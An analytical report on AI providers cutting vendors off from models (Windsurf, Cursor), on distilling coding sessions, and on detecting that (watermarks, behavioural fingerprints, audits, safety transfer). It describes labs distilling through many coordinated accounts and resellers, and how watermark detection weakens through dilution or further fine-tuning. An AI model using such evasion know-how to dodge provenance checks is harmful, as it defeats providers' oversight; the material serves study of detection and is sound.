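A provider that distrusts a vendor can stop selling to it without going to court or proving that the vendor trained a model on coding sessions. Anthropic did this to the code editor Windsurf in June 2025. In August 2026 OpenAI gave notice that it would do the same to Cursor, but it abandoned the plan before Cursor lost access to any model it already had. Each vendor had, or was about to have, an owner that makes competing models.

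### Windsurf loses Claude

In spring 2025 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion, though neither company had confirmed a deal. Windsurf was growing quickly, with annual revenue of $100 million by April, according to Techzine's *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic (update)* (2025). Claude was the most popular model in Windsurf's agent.

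When Anthropic launched Claude 4 in May, Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Cognition's agent Devin could offer the new models on the first day, but Windsurf could not.

In early June Anthropic also withdrew nearly all of the capacity it sold directly to Windsurf for the older models Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the "Thinking" version of 3.7. Windsurf had less than a week's notice, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news*. Windsurf could still buy some access through other companies that host the models, but not enough to meet demand.

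Windsurf therefore took these models away from free users and people trying out its paid plan. They could still use Claude by entering their own Anthropic API key in Windsurf's settings and paying Anthropic for each request. The same workaround gave access to Claude Sonnet 4. Users complained that this was more expensive and complicated than choosing Claude from Windsurf's menu. As a substitute, Windsurf promoted Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and temporarily cut its price by a quarter.

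Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, called the decision disappointing and said the company had been willing to pay for the full capacity. Windsurf also warned that Anthropic's conduct would "harm many in the industry, not just Windsurf".

Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, gave two reasons at a conference that week. The main one was that OpenAI was the expected buyer, and he said it would be "odd" for Anthropic to supply OpenAI with its models, The Decoder reported. The other was that Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to save it for customers who would stay. He added that new infrastructure from Amazon would ease the shortage.

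The two reasons are compatible. A shortage explains why Anthropic had to turn some business away, and the expected sale explains why it chose Windsurf's. The shortage alone would not explain why Cursor, Copilot and Devin got Claude 4 at launch.

Neither Anthropic nor Windsurf has publicly given training on sessions as a reason for the cut-off. The Decoder speculated that Anthropic might have wanted to keep data generated by Claude away from OpenAI. The guess is reasonable, since Windsurf had released its SWE-1 models that May and had studied its users' sessions to build them. OpenAI would have acquired those sessions along with the company.

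Anthropic apparently restored Windsurf's access to Claude because OpenAI was no longer buying the company. OpenAI's purchase fell through in July 2025. Google hired Mohan and some of his colleagues, and Cognition bought the rest of the company a few days later. Cognition announced that Windsurf again had full access to the latest Claude models, about six weeks after losing it. Cognition kept Windsurf's archive and went on training SWE models, so if Anthropic's main worry had been a vendor learning from Claude's sessions, it would have had the same worry about the new owner.

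### Rival laboratories as customers

Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude at the start of August 2025. Wired reported that OpenAI had connected Claude to internal tools and compared it with its own models. An Anthropic spokesperson said that OpenAI's technical staff had also been using Claude's coding tools before the launch of GPT-5, in breach of Anthropic's terms. OpenAI replied that evaluating other companies' models is standard industry practice. Anthropic said it would still provide access for benchmarking and safety tests. The dispute was about OpenAI using Claude while building a competing product, and Anthropic did not publicly accuse OpenAI of training on Claude's replies.

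xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, trained coding models on Claude's outputs for months, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's xAI reportedly trained its coding models on Claude outputs*, which relays reporting by The Information. Its engineers reportedly kept using Claude through other channels after Anthropic revoked the company's official access in January 2026.

In both cases Anthropic acted against a laboratory that was itself using Claude, so the people inconvenienced were the laboratory's own staff. When a provider cuts off a vendor such as Windsurf, thousands of developers who have no part in the dispute also lose access to a model.

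### OpenAI's notice to Cursor

SpaceX absorbed xAI in February 2026 and completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August. On 28 August, OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to end its contract with Cursor and proposed 12 November as the last day. Cursor would keep the OpenAI models it already had until then, but would not get new ones.

OpenAI said that, because of its experience with Musk's companies, it could not be confident SpaceX would follow its terms of service. It said that after Musk bought Twitter, which is now also part of SpaceX, the company broke its contract with OpenAI, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms.

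OpenAI also had a safety concern, which would apply even if SpaceX never trained on GPT sessions. OpenAI relies on custom contracts with large partners to keep their use of its models safe and within its terms. It said it had "a new level of accountability" for its next model, Astra, whose hacking abilities it rates as critical.

OpenAI could end the contract under a *change-of-control clause*, which lets one party cancel if the other gets a new owner. Companies use such clauses because a contract depends partly on trust in the people running the other company, and a sale can replace them. OpenAI said that its clause gave it only a limited time to cancel and that it was giving the maximum notice the contract provided. The proposed shutoff date was exactly 90 days after SpaceX completed the purchase, which suggests that the clause sets a 90-day limit, although neither company has published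 the contract.

The clause mattered because it didn't require OpenAI to prove wrongdoing by Cursor. In its statement, OpenAI accused Musk's other companies of breaking contracts but did not accuse Cursor of doing so. The market research firm IDC also noted in *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) that nobody had accused Cursor itself of misusing OpenAI's models.

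### Musk's testimony

According to The Decoder, Musk testified in April 2026, while he was suing OpenAI, that xAI had "partially" used OpenAI's models to train Grok, and he called the practice industry standard. His lawsuit failed in May.

OpenAI goes further and describes the testimony as an admission that xAI had broken OpenAI's terms. Musk reportedly conceded that xAI trained on OpenAI's models. Whether this broke a contract depends on how xAI got the outputs, since a training ban usually doesn't bind someone who received them second-hand. If xAI collected them through its own OpenAI account, OpenAI's description is fair. OpenAI also pointed out that xAI's own terms contain similar restrictions, which makes it harder for Musk to dismiss the ban as unreasonable.

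The testimony is good evidence that Grok's developers were willing to train on a competitor's outputs. It is weaker evidence that Cursor's existing team was willing to, since that team had worked with OpenAI for years without any public accusation of this kind. But SpaceX, as the new owner, could overrule the team, and it now controlled both Cursor's logs and the Grok models that could be trained on them.

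OpenAI did not mention that Grok 4.5 had already been trained on a large body of Cursor data, the example closest to its concern. OpenAI may have had no evidence that the data included GPT sessions, or its contract may have prevented it from discussing the matter.

### Cursor's reply

Cursor played down the loss, saying OpenAI's models accounted for only about 5% of its users' traffic. Musk said he "couldn't care less". tbreak reported that Cursor would lose only OpenAI's models and keep Claude, Gemini and Grok.

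Most of Cursor's users would hardly have noticed the cut-off, since OpenAI's models handled only 5% of its traffic, but even that share could provide a lot of training data. If a vendor had logged five million sessions and GPT had answered 5% of them, it would have 250,000 GPT sessions, fifty times the number of successful trajectories that greatly improved the student model of Slinko and colleagues. OpenAI's share of Cursor's archive could also be larger than 5%, because the figure describes traffic in August 2026, and Cursor had offered OpenAI's models for years before it had any of its own.

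### What happened on November 12

OpenAI extended its 12 November deadline for cutting off Cursor's access to its models (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*). The extension was temporary and covered only the models Cursor already had (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Reverses Course and Keeps Its Models in SpaceX's Grok Build*), and the two companies continued negotiating.

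On 2 December OpenAI announced a new agreement with SpaceX and dropped its plan to cut the SpaceX-owned editor's access to its models (Reuters, *OpenAI Reverses Plan To Cut SpaceX-Owned Grok Build Access To Its Models*, 2026). SpaceX had renamed the editor Grok Build that same week. Grok Build now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including the Astra models that OpenAI had planned to withhold.

OpenAI said the agreement includes stronger protections on how its models and their outputs can be used. It also credited "important technical progress" by both teams. The companies have not published the protections or explained the technical work. The protections might, for example, forbid SpaceX from training on GPT's replies, require it to store them separately, or let OpenAI inspect how SpaceX handles them. It is unclear whether the protections apply to sessions that Cursor logged before December.

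The refusal to supply new models was the only part of the August plan that took effect. Cursor's standard service did not have Astra until the December agreement, much as Windsurf did not have Claude 4 before it lost the older Claude models.

### Why Anthropic kept supplying Cursor

Anthropic kept Claude available in Cursor after SpaceX bought Cursor. This is hard to reconcile with Kaplan's explanation of the Windsurf decision, that it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. Selling Claude to SpaceX was at least as odd, since Anthropic had cut off xAI only months earlier.

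IDC suggests that the reason is computing power. Anthropic rents some from SpaceX, and IDC thinks this may matter more to Anthropic than competition from Cursor and Grok. IDC presents this as a plausible inference, and Anthropic has not confirmed it, but it would explain both decisions. In June 2025 Anthropic was short of computing power and Windsurf was using some of it. By August 2026 Cursor's owner was one of Anthropic's suppliers.

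Other explanations are possible. Cursor is an important sales channel for Claude, and Anthropic's contract with it may already restrict what SpaceX can do with Claude's replies. The contract may also have lacked a clause letting Anthropic leave quickly, although Anthropic's standard terms let it end a contract on 30 days' notice.

Whatever the reason, Anthropic accepted a greater risk of copying at Cursor than it would have faced at Windsurf, because SpaceX was openly training Grok on Cursor's data, while OpenAI had not completed its purchase of Windsurf. Fear that a competitor would learn from Claude's sessions was therefore not enough to make Anthropic stop supplying a vendor.

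### What happens to the sessions

When a provider cuts off a vendor's access, the vendor keeps the sessions already on its servers. A vendor that had logged 10,000 sessions a day from one provider's models for two years would have 7.3 million. If the provider then gave 76 days' notice, as OpenAI did, the vendor would collect another 760,000 before losing access. Cutting it off immediately would have made the archive only 9% smaller.

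The last 760,000 sessions could be the most valuable if they came from the provider's newest and best model. OpenAI's plan avoided this by continuing to supply its existing models but no new ones during the notice period, which protects a new model's abilities without taking away anything developers already use.

An archive of sessions loses some of its value as better models appear, but a vendor could still use it for midtraining long after losing access to the model that produced the sessions. Singhal and colleagues midtrained on trajectories from older teachers.

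A cut-off does more to stop training that needs the teacher model to be available. An old archive can't supply the kind of corrections that Lauffer and colleagues collected, because it doesn't contain Claude's responses to the mistakes of the vendor's new model. A cut-off vendor would also lose the sessions in which a developer gives up on the vendor's model and switches to Claude or GPT.

A cut-off may not end access completely. Windsurf could still buy some Claude capacity from other hosts, and xAI's engineers reportedly kept using Claude after January 2026. Employees of a large company can open personal accounts, and several cloud companies sell the popular models. A provider can easily stop serving a vendor's millions of users by ending one contract, but it is much harder to stop a small team from collecting a few thousand answers, which can be enough for fine-tuning.

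A cut-off also increases the vendor's need for a replacement. IDC expected OpenAI's withdrawal to give SpaceX a stronger incentive to turn Grok into a direct competitor to the leading coding models. A vendor that has been cut off still has its logs and now has more reason to train on them. The training ban may still apply, but the provider can no longer enforce it by threatening to cut off access.

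A provider that wants to protect its outputs needs promises about what happens to the logs, such as deletion, separate storage or inspections. Threatening to cut off access can help it get them. OpenAI obtained stronger protections from SpaceX after giving notice, though the published statements don't establish how much the threat contributed. The threat is much weaker if the vendor believes it can replace the provider's models.

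### The loophole in using one's own key

Both Windsurf and Cursor left developers a way to keep using the withdrawn models. OpenAI published a guide for Cursor users in September 2026 that listed three options:

| Option | Who bills the developer | Whose agent does the work |
|---|---|---|
| Enter an OpenAI key in Cursor | OpenAI | Cursor's |
| Connect Cursor to a cloud host such as Amazon Bedrock or Azure | The host | Cursor's |
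| Install OpenAI's Codex extension inside Cursor | OpenAI | OpenAI's |

The first option does little to keep GPT's replies away from SpaceX, because requests made with a developer's own key still go through Cursor's servers. If the payment session ran on GPT this way, Cursor would handle all twelve steps. The developer's privacy settings and Cursor's agreements with OpenAI would mainly determine whether Cursor could keep those steps and train on them.

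IDC argues that having developers use their own API keys could help OpenAI, because each developer would have a direct contract with it, and OpenAI could more easily trace outputs and enforce its terms. This is true of the developers, but the company OpenAI distrusted was SpaceX. Under the old arrangement, Cursor bought GPT's replies and had made promises to OpenAI about how it would use them. When developers use their own keys, they are the buyers, and SpaceX could argue that its promises to OpenAI don't cover those sessions. The change could therefore weaken OpenAI's legal position against SpaceX.

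The Codex extension would protect OpenAI better. It runs OpenAI's own agent instead of Cursor's and doesn't depend on Cursor's model menu. The finished code would still be in a project open in Cursor, but Cursor's logs would mostly lack the detours and checks that make a session useful for training.

### What developers lose

According to OpenAI, a user's own API key would have worked in Cursor's local chat and agent, but not in autocomplete, automatic model selection, cloud agents, scheduled automations or the command-line version. A team that had set up a GPT agent to review its code every night, for example, would have had to choose another model or rebuild the job elsewhere.

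Cursor's own models, including Composer 2.5 and Grok 4.5, also stop working while an OpenAI key is enabled, according to a reply in *Bad request error when using cursor models with openai api key enabled*, a thread on Cursor's forum. The reply describes this as expected behaviour. A developer who wants GPT for difficult tasks and Composer for easy ones therefore has to keep changing the settings.

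Developers who use their own API key also have to pay for all their usage. A session that makes 46 tool calls and sends an average of 40,000 tokens with each would use 1.84 million input tokens. At GPT-5.4's March 2026 price of $2.50 per million, the input alone would cost $4.60, and ten such sessions a day would cost $46, though discounts for repeated text can lower this considerably. A monthly subscription has a predictable price and may provide more computing than the fee covers.

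How much warning a provider gives greatly affects these costs. Windsurf had less than a week to find other capacity and tell its users, while Cursor had 76 days and then an extension. Many companies have to approve a new supplier before their programmers can send it any code, and approval can easily take longer than a week.

### Whether providers are protecting their models or their products

Both providers sell coding agents that compete with the vendors they supply, so critics can argue that a cut-off is simply a way to weaken a competitor. IDC says OpenAI's decision "turns model access into a competitive instrument". Once Cursor stopped offering OpenAI's models, developers who wanted an easy way to use the best GPT models would have had more reason to choose Codex, which OpenAI's guide also recommended as one of the replacements.

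The argument is strong in Windsurf's case because Anthropic more or less agreed with it. Kaplan said Anthropic didn't want to supply a direct competitor, and he did not claim that Windsurf had misused Claude. But the competitor he meant was OpenAI, not Windsurf's editor. Anthropic had been selling Claude Code since February 2025 and still supplied Claude 4 to Cursor, Copilot and Devin, which all compete with Claude Code. If Anthropic had wanted to weaken Claude Code's competitors, Cursor would have been a more obvious target than Windsurf.

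OpenAI also supplied Cursor for years while they competed for the same developers, and gave notice only after SpaceX took over Cursor. That timing fits OpenAI's stated distrust of Musk's companies, but also a wish not to strengthen a rival laboratory. The two motives are hard to separate because a rival that makes its own models is both the most dangerous competitor and the one that could gain most from the logs.

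OpenAI's later conduct makes the purely commercial explanation less convincing. The December agreement put Astra into a competitor's editor, which would have defeated any aim of pushing developers towards Codex. OpenAI accepted this after obtaining protections for its outputs, which suggests that its concern about them was at least partly genuine. Money could also have influenced the decision, since OpenAI would otherwise have lost revenue from a large customer. The companies did not disclose the financial terms.

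Anthropic's decisions about which vendors to supply have followed its commercial relationships more closely than the risk of copying. It cut off Windsurf when OpenAI was expected to buy it, resumed supply when Cognition bought it, and kept supplying Cursor under SpaceX, although all three vendors were training models of their own. If Anthropic had been worried only about copying, it would have treated vendors according to what they did with its outputs. It would have asked for limits on training and storage first, and applied the same rules to every vendor that trained its own models.

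Vendors have to plan for losing access even if no provider ever cuts them off. Much of a coding tool's appeal comes from offering several companies' models in one place, and under a change-of-control clause, selling the vendor to one of those companies can put access to the others' models at risk. SpaceX paid $60 billion for Cursor and received OpenAI's notice two weeks later. A laboratory that wants to buy a vendor now has to consider which models the tool could still offer after the purchase, though it would get the logs of past sessions either way.

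## Whether anyone can tell that a model learned from another's sessions

A vendor's promise not to train on Claude's or GPT's replies is hard to rely on if nobody can check it. The vendor has the logs and the training data. Anthropic and OpenAI have only the requests they answered, and outsiders have only the finished model.

### What the vendor can look up

A vendor that labels each reply with the model's name can count the Claude sessions in its archive, leave them out of a training run, and show an auditor that it left them out. The label has to stay attached while engineers anonymise a session, cut it into training examples and perhaps send it to a partner company. One label per session isn't enough if the developer switched models partway through.

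Many sessions in GitHub's public agent logs list no model, and a reseller may advertise one model and quietly answer with another. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (Wang, Xie et al., 2026) presents a test for this kind of substitution. Its coding tasks reveal whether a model checks its edits, how it recovers from a temporary failure, and what it does when the specification and the tests disagree. When all 24 models were in the reference set, the test identified the right one in 91% to 99% of cases, depending on the harness. When some were left out, it attributed 12% to 15% of their runs to a model in the set, and correctly identified only 71% to 76% of the runs from models in the set.

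This test requires querying a live model. A vendor with unlabelled old sessions would have to work out which model produced them from the trajectories alone.

### What the provider sees

Anthropic's February 2026 announcement about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax shows how a provider can detect direct distillation. DeepSeek's accounts, which produced over 150,000 of the 16 million exchanges reported, shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of requests at coordinated times. Some prompts asked Claude for things that mainly a model developer would want, such as the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer, or grades that could serve as rewards in training. Moonshot spread 3.4 million exchanges over hundreds of accounts of different types, but Anthropic matched request metadata to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 accounts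 at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

The pattern became clear only when Anthropic looked at many accounts together, because a single request could look innocent. One of Anthropic's examples is a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. Any company might send that once, but these accounts sent variations of such prompts tens of thousands of times. The volume per account was also modest, averaging about 670 exchanges (16 million across 24,000 accounts). That is roughly the number in 15 average coding sessions if every tool call counts as an exchange.

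A vendor's ordinary traffic, which comes from developers doing their own work, looks nothing like this. The decision to train on the replies also leaves no trace in the requests. Suppose two vendors serve identical developers through identical harnesses, and one deletes its logs every night while the other trains on them. Claude receives the same payment session from both, so

$$\frac{P(\text{requests} \mid \text{the vendor trains on its logs})}{P(\text{requests} \mid \text{the vendor deletes its logs})} = 1$$

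Statisticians call this the likelihood ratio. When it equals 1, the evidence favours neither explanation, and a better classifier or longer monitoring can't change that.

The provider can find evidence of training only if the vendor sends extra requests for that purpose, such as fifty repeat attempts at the payment bug. The provider might also notice the vendor's traffic falling as the vendor's own model improves, but that would happen whatever data the model had learned from.

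### Habits that pass from teacher to student

Outsiders have to look for traces of the teacher in the student's behaviour. *Agent trajectories as programs* (Oderinwale, 2026) compared ten coding agents on SWE-bench tasks, reducing each run to a sequence of actions such as searching the project, reading a file, editing and running a test. A classifier given only these sequences identified the right agent 85.7% of the time, compared with 11.1% for guessing. Some of this success came from the harnesses. The classifier identified agents in rigid harnesses almost perfectly, but it often confused GPT-4 with Claude 3 Opus, which ran in the same flexible harness.

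One of the ten agents was SWE-agent-LM-32B, a Qwen model fine-tuned on trajectories from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Oderinwale compared 284 of Claude's runs with 498 of the fine-tuned model's.

The student used every kind of action that Claude, its teacher, used. This is weak evidence of copying, because both models ran in SWE-agent, a harness that supplies the available commands. A student of GPT in the same harness might have used them all too.

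The student's actions were also less varied. Oderinwale measured this with entropy:

$$H = -\sum_a p(a) \log_2 p(a)$$

Here $p(a)$ is the share of a model's actions that are of type $a$. The student's entropy was 0.41 bits below Claude's, about the same as the drop from eight equally common actions (3 bits) to six (2.58 bits). Fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples could easily cause such a drop, no matter who wrote them.

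Finally, Oderinwale measured how many of the teacher's tool signatures, its patterns of tool use, also appeared in the student's runs. The overlap was 0.204 when the student passed the task and 0.193 when it failed. Oderinwale suggests that imitating the teacher's procedure could help a student succeed, but a gap of 0.011 is too small to support this. If 200 of the 498 runs passed and the overlap had a standard deviation of 0.1 across runs (the 200 and the 0.1 are invented), chance alone would produce a gap at least this large almost one time in four. Passing runs are also likely to involve easier tasks, and simple repairs look much the same whoever does them, which could produce a gap without any imitation.

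A broader comparison uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two models' mixes of actions are:

$$\text{JSD}(p,q) = H\!\left(\frac{p+q}{2}\right) - \frac{H(p)+H(q)}{2}$$

It is 0 for identical mixes and 1 for mixes with no action in common.

| Comparison | Divergence |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its student | 0.250 |
| Models of one family, across generations | 0.518 |
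| The same model in two harnesses | 0.533 |

The student was much closer to Claude, its teacher, than successive models of one family were to each other. But the same model differed between harnesses about twice as much as the student differed from Claude. A comparison of Composer in Cursor with Claude in Claude Code would therefore largely measure the difference between the two harnesses.

The most specific clue is a habit of creating a new file and then immediately running a test, which distinguished both Claude 3.7 and its student from the other agents. Claude overused this pair of actions by a factor of 9.7 and the student by a factor of 6.0, though it made up only 2% to 3% of their transitions between actions.

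The ten agents included neither the Qwen model before fine-tuning nor a copy trained on another teacher's trajectories, so it is unclear how much of the resemblance came from Claude. Oderinwale also started from a known teacher and student, so the result does not show how often the method would wrongly flag a model of unknown origin. Wang and colleagues have not checked whether a student that imitates Claude would pass for Claude in their test, but they cite work in which a provider could tune a weaker model to mimic another's fingerprint.

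### Watermarks that survive training

A provider can make its replies easier to trace by adding a *watermark*. A language model normally uses random numbers to choose each next word according to the words' probabilities. A watermark replaces those random numbers with numbers computed from a secret key and the preceding words. Readers see no difference, but someone with the key can check whether the word choices match these numbers more often than expected by chance. Researchers call a watermark *radioactive* if a model trained on the marked text picks up a detectable trace of it.

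In one common method, which Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *TextSeal*, build on, the model picks the word $v$ with the highest value of $R_v^{1/p_v}$. Here $p_v$ is the probability the model gives to that word, and $R_v$ is the key's number for it, between 0 and 1. Suppose the key gives 0.3 to word A and 0.8 to word B:

| Probabilities | Value for A | Value for B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
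| 50% and 50% | 0.09 | 0.64 | B, because of the key |
| 99% and 1% | 0.30 | almost 0 | A, whatever the model's usual random numbers would give in nearly every case |

A watermark needs places where the model has a real choice of what to write, and code has fewer of them than prose. According to *Sequential Behavioral Watermarking for LLM Agents* (2026), tool results dilute word-level marks, and the marks largely disappear when a decision becomes a short tool call. Eleven of the twelve steps in the payment session are tool calls, and Claude's closing report to the developer would carry more of the mark than its edits.

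Claude's text now has a watermark. *How Claude's text watermark works* (Anthropic, August 2026) describes it as a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text and confirms that code generally carries less of it. According to *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the mark covers replies sent through Anthropic's API and its cloud partners, so it should be present in the replies that vendors log. Anthropic offers detection only to selected organisations, such as regulators and independent researchers. The mark also does not identify the customer, so even a perfect test could only establish that a student model had learned from Claude's text, not whose sessions supplied it.

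Anthropic's watermark can't be used to detect training on sessions logged before it was introduced. Grok 4.6's Cursor data ends in June 2026, before that point, so finding no watermark in Grok would not show that it had never trained on Claude sessions.

Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed measurements of how watermarks survive distillation in *Watermark Basins*. They trained 1,200 student models, using 24 different starting models, on mathematical solutions from a watermarked teacher. To test a suspect model, they collect its answers and calculate how a small separate model would have to change to make those answers more likely. They repeat the calculation for text the teacher wrote under the real key and under 999 decoy keys, and remove the changes that ordinary models also produce. Requiring the suspect to match the real key better than all 999 decoys gives a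 false alarm probability of 1 in 1,000.

At that strict threshold, they detected 79% of the students when the watermark depended on one preceding token and 45% when it depended on three. An earlier method managed 29% and 1.3%. Several of their other results bear on coding sessions:

- With a mark that depended on three tokens, detection was no better than chance when at most 10% of the training examples carried it, but exceeded 90% when three quarters did (at a 1% false-alarm rate).
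- Students that had learned mathematics from the teacher showed almost no trace in coding tests, where detection was 1% to 5% at the same false-alarm rate. A provider would need to test the skill it suspects a vendor of copying.
- Fine-tuning on unmarked data afterwards greatly weakened the evidence in the student's answers, while reinforcement learning left it detectable.

A vendor that mixed a few Claude sessions into a large body of other data might therefore escape detection. But 10% of the training set in this experiment was only 190 examples, and the experiment did not test whether 100,000 marked sessions in a much larger mixture would be easier to detect.

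The fine-tuned students in *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) also inherited a watermark. The test flagged 79% to 81% of their texts. It also flagged 1.3% to 1.4% of texts from control students, which had learned from an unmarked teacher. This false positive rate is slightly above the intended 1%, so the paper recommends using control students to set the threshold. In *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, Xu and Robey (2026) choose the teacher's words specifically to be detectable in a student. They report stronger detection than earlier methods with little loss of quality, including on short programming problems.

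### Marks in actions and scores

A mark can also be an action. In *Watermarking LLM Agent Trajectories*, Meng, Gong and colleagues (2026) took 2,000 software trajectories by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and added a harmless step to 5% of them, such as checking that a newly created file exists. They paired the step with a fixed phrase in the user's request. If a suspect model takes the step more often when the phrase is present, it probably trained on the marked collection.

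The detection score is how often a marked student model would rank above an unmarked one, where 50% is guessing. Detection scored 88% with one kind of extra step and 94% with another for a student with 7 billion parameters, but only 52% to 59% for one with 3 billion. A mark in the syntax of the code scored close to chance.

Anthropic would struggle to use this method in live sessions, because it would have to alter developers' requests and make them pay for needless steps by Claude. The method suits a company that publishes a collection of sessions, or a vendor that wants to trace where its own logs have gone.

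Some training uses a provider's model as a judge instead of a teacher, as Anthropic says DeepSeek did with Claude. The student then never trains on the provider's text, so a text watermark can't reach it. *Radioactive Feedback* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts the mark in the judge's scores. The judge scores one of two acceptable approaches slightly higher, such as top-down over bottom-up programming, and the student gradually learns to use that approach more often. The test detected all eight marked students and raised no false alarms on 40 controls, though with only 40 controls the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 7%. The method wouldn't reveal training on developers' accept and reject decisions, since the provider doesn't control those. A provider using it would also be selling customers slightly skewed scores.

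### Naming a teacher without a watermark

Older sessions carry no mark, so an investigator would need another way to recognise their author. Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught You That?*, found that shared words and phrases were unreliable evidence of a teacher, but that students imitated their teachers' grammatical patterns. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, get much better results by comparing the suspect with an earlier version of itself. For each possible teacher, they calculate

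$$f = \ell_R(y) - \ell_S(y)$$

where $y$ is text by that teacher, and $\ell_R$ and $\ell_S$ are the average losses per token of the earlier version and the suspect. A lower loss means the model finds the text more predictable. Suppose the loss on Claude's text fell from 1.20 to 0.90 between versions, while the loss on GPT's text fell from 1.20 to 1.10. Claude would score 0.30 and GPT 0.10, making Claude the likelier teacher.

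This method correctly identified the teacher of all 19 student models that Rawat and colleagues trained, and of seven public models that had learned from DeepSeek R1. In one trial, 32 training examples were enough to do this. But the method failed completely on the R1 students when the investigators had R1's final answers without its reasoning. Claude's raw reasoning is hidden from both vendors and investigators. The method also needs the suspect model's token probabilities, which the seller of a closed model doesn't have to reveal.

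Picking the most likely teacher model from a list is easier than deciding whether the real teacher is on the list at all. *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) treats the basic problem as a multiple-choice question, so the answer is always one of the listed models. When Rawat and colleagues required strong evidence before naming a teacher, they identified the teachers of 13 of the 19 students. When they removed the real teacher from the list, the test wrongly named another model in 5 of the 19 cases if it had been calibrated without any of that teacher's students, and in none if some had been included.

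| Work | Trace | Detected | False alarms | Material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | Watermark in text | 79% or 45% of students | 0.1% | Mathematics |
| *WoE Wrote It?* | Watermark in text | 79–81% of texts | 1.3–1.4% | Web text |
| Li and colleagues | Preferences in scores | 8 of 8 students | 0 of 40 | Code and mathematics |
| Rawat and colleagues | Change since an earlier version | 13 of 19 students | 0 or 5 of 19 | Mathematics |

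None of these experiments used sessions from a commercial coding tool.

### Other ways to end up resembling Claude

Even solid evidence that a model learned from Claude would not prove that its maker trained on customers' sessions. Many public projects contain code written by Claude, and Claude's watermark remains in copied text. GitHub's public agent logs also contain many Claude sessions.

Composer's base model, Kimi, is another possible source, because it may have learned from Claude before Cursor trained it further. Rawat and colleagues' method can account for this by using Kimi as the earlier version and measuring only what changed afterwards. Investigators can't do the same for Windsurf's SWE-1, whose base model is unknown. Rawat and colleagues warn that their findings about real models of unknown origin are only preliminary because today's models are so entangled.

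Similar training can also produce similar habits. If a harness tells every model to run the tests after an edit, its logs will show both Claude and GPT doing so. Reinforcement learning that rewards passing tests may teach a model the same habit without training it on another model's sessions.

| Possible source of the resemblance | Comparison that would help |
|---|---|
| Public code | The same model trained on the public code but not the sessions |
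| The harness | Suspect, Claude and an unrelated model in one harness |
| The base model | The base before the vendor's training |
| Practice on tests | The same reinforcement learning without the sessions |

Outsiders can run the harness comparison if the vendor's model works outside its own tool. The vendor would have to run or permit most of the others.

### What an audit would need to see

An audit therefore has to start with the training data. For each model reply, the auditor would need a record of which model wrote it, when, how the vendor obtained it, and whether the vendor's model was trained to reproduce it or only given it as context. For the payment session, the auditor might find that the vendor used the developer's request as a practice task, scored attempts with the shop's own refund test, and excluded all twelve of Claude's steps. Microsoft's data summary for MAI-Code-1.1-Flash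 provides some of this information, but it is the company's own account.

The auditor also has to make sure that no training data is missing. Before training starts, the vendor could record each data file's cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if the file changes. The auditor could then check that the training run read those files and no others. If the provider had kept copies of its replies, the auditor could search the data for matching passages. Whole-file hashes would not find these matches, because vendors reformat sessions before training on them.

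Access to the model would help an auditor test the records. With the base model, saved versions from each stage of training and their token probabilities, the auditor could look for the point when Claude's text suddenly became more predictable. A more direct test would be to train two small models, one with the disputed sessions and one without, as Singhal and colleagues did to measure what trajectories contributed. Neither test would show what the base model's maker had trained on, so the auditor would need that company's records too.

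The provider would be a poor auditor because it competes with the vendor and the logs contain customers' private code. An independent firm could inspect the data and report only whether the vendor had kept its promises. Any audit depends on records the vendor made at the time. If its engineers stripped the model names from old sessions, the vendor may no longer be able to tell which ones Claude wrote.

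## Whether safety training survives the copying

Anthropic warns on a help page that "safety controls may be lost" when another company trains a model on Claude's outputs, but the page cites no test. Claude's caution could also survive the copying, since a model trained to reproduce thousands of sessions like the payment session, in which Claude leaves a live key alone, might learn that caution along with Claude's skill.

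Experiments mostly support Anthropic's warning about refusals. The results are more mixed for the limits a model respects during a task, because a student model can learn some of them from its teacher's actions if the training data contains the right cases.

### What a log can carry

Safety covers several behaviours, and a session log records some of them much better than others.

| Part of safety | What the log contains |
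|---|---|
| Refusing a harmful request | A short refusal, in very few sessions |
| Respecting limits during a task | What Claude did instead of crossing the limit |
| Asking before a risky action | The question, the developer's answer and Claude's next step |
| Safeguards outside the model | At most a blocked reply |

Limits are hard to learn from a log because respecting one often means doing nothing. In step 9, Claude opens a settings file that contains a live key, and in step 10 it rewrites a function without using the key. A student model could learn from this to leave live keys alone, or only that an edit tends to follow a look at the settings. The session supports both lessons equally, and the log omits Claude's reasoning, which might have mentioned the key. To learn the general rule, the student model would need many sessions in which Claude passes up different chances to overstep.

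Requests for permission leave a fuller record in the training data. If Claude asks whether it may delete a table, gets permission and finishes the job, the session counts as a success, so a vendor would probably keep it. The harness also provides some of this protection, because it can require developers to approve commands whichever model it runs.

The safeguards outside the model include filters that check requests and replies, and staff who watch for misuse and suspend accounts. Training on Claude's text cannot reproduce these, so Anthropic's claim is clearly true of them. A vendor that replaces Claude with its own model has to build these safeguards itself.

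### How a filter removes refusals

Few developers ask a coding agent for something harmful, so refusals are rare in the logs. Filtering for successful sessions then removes most of them, because a refusal produces no code that could pass a test or that a developer could accept.

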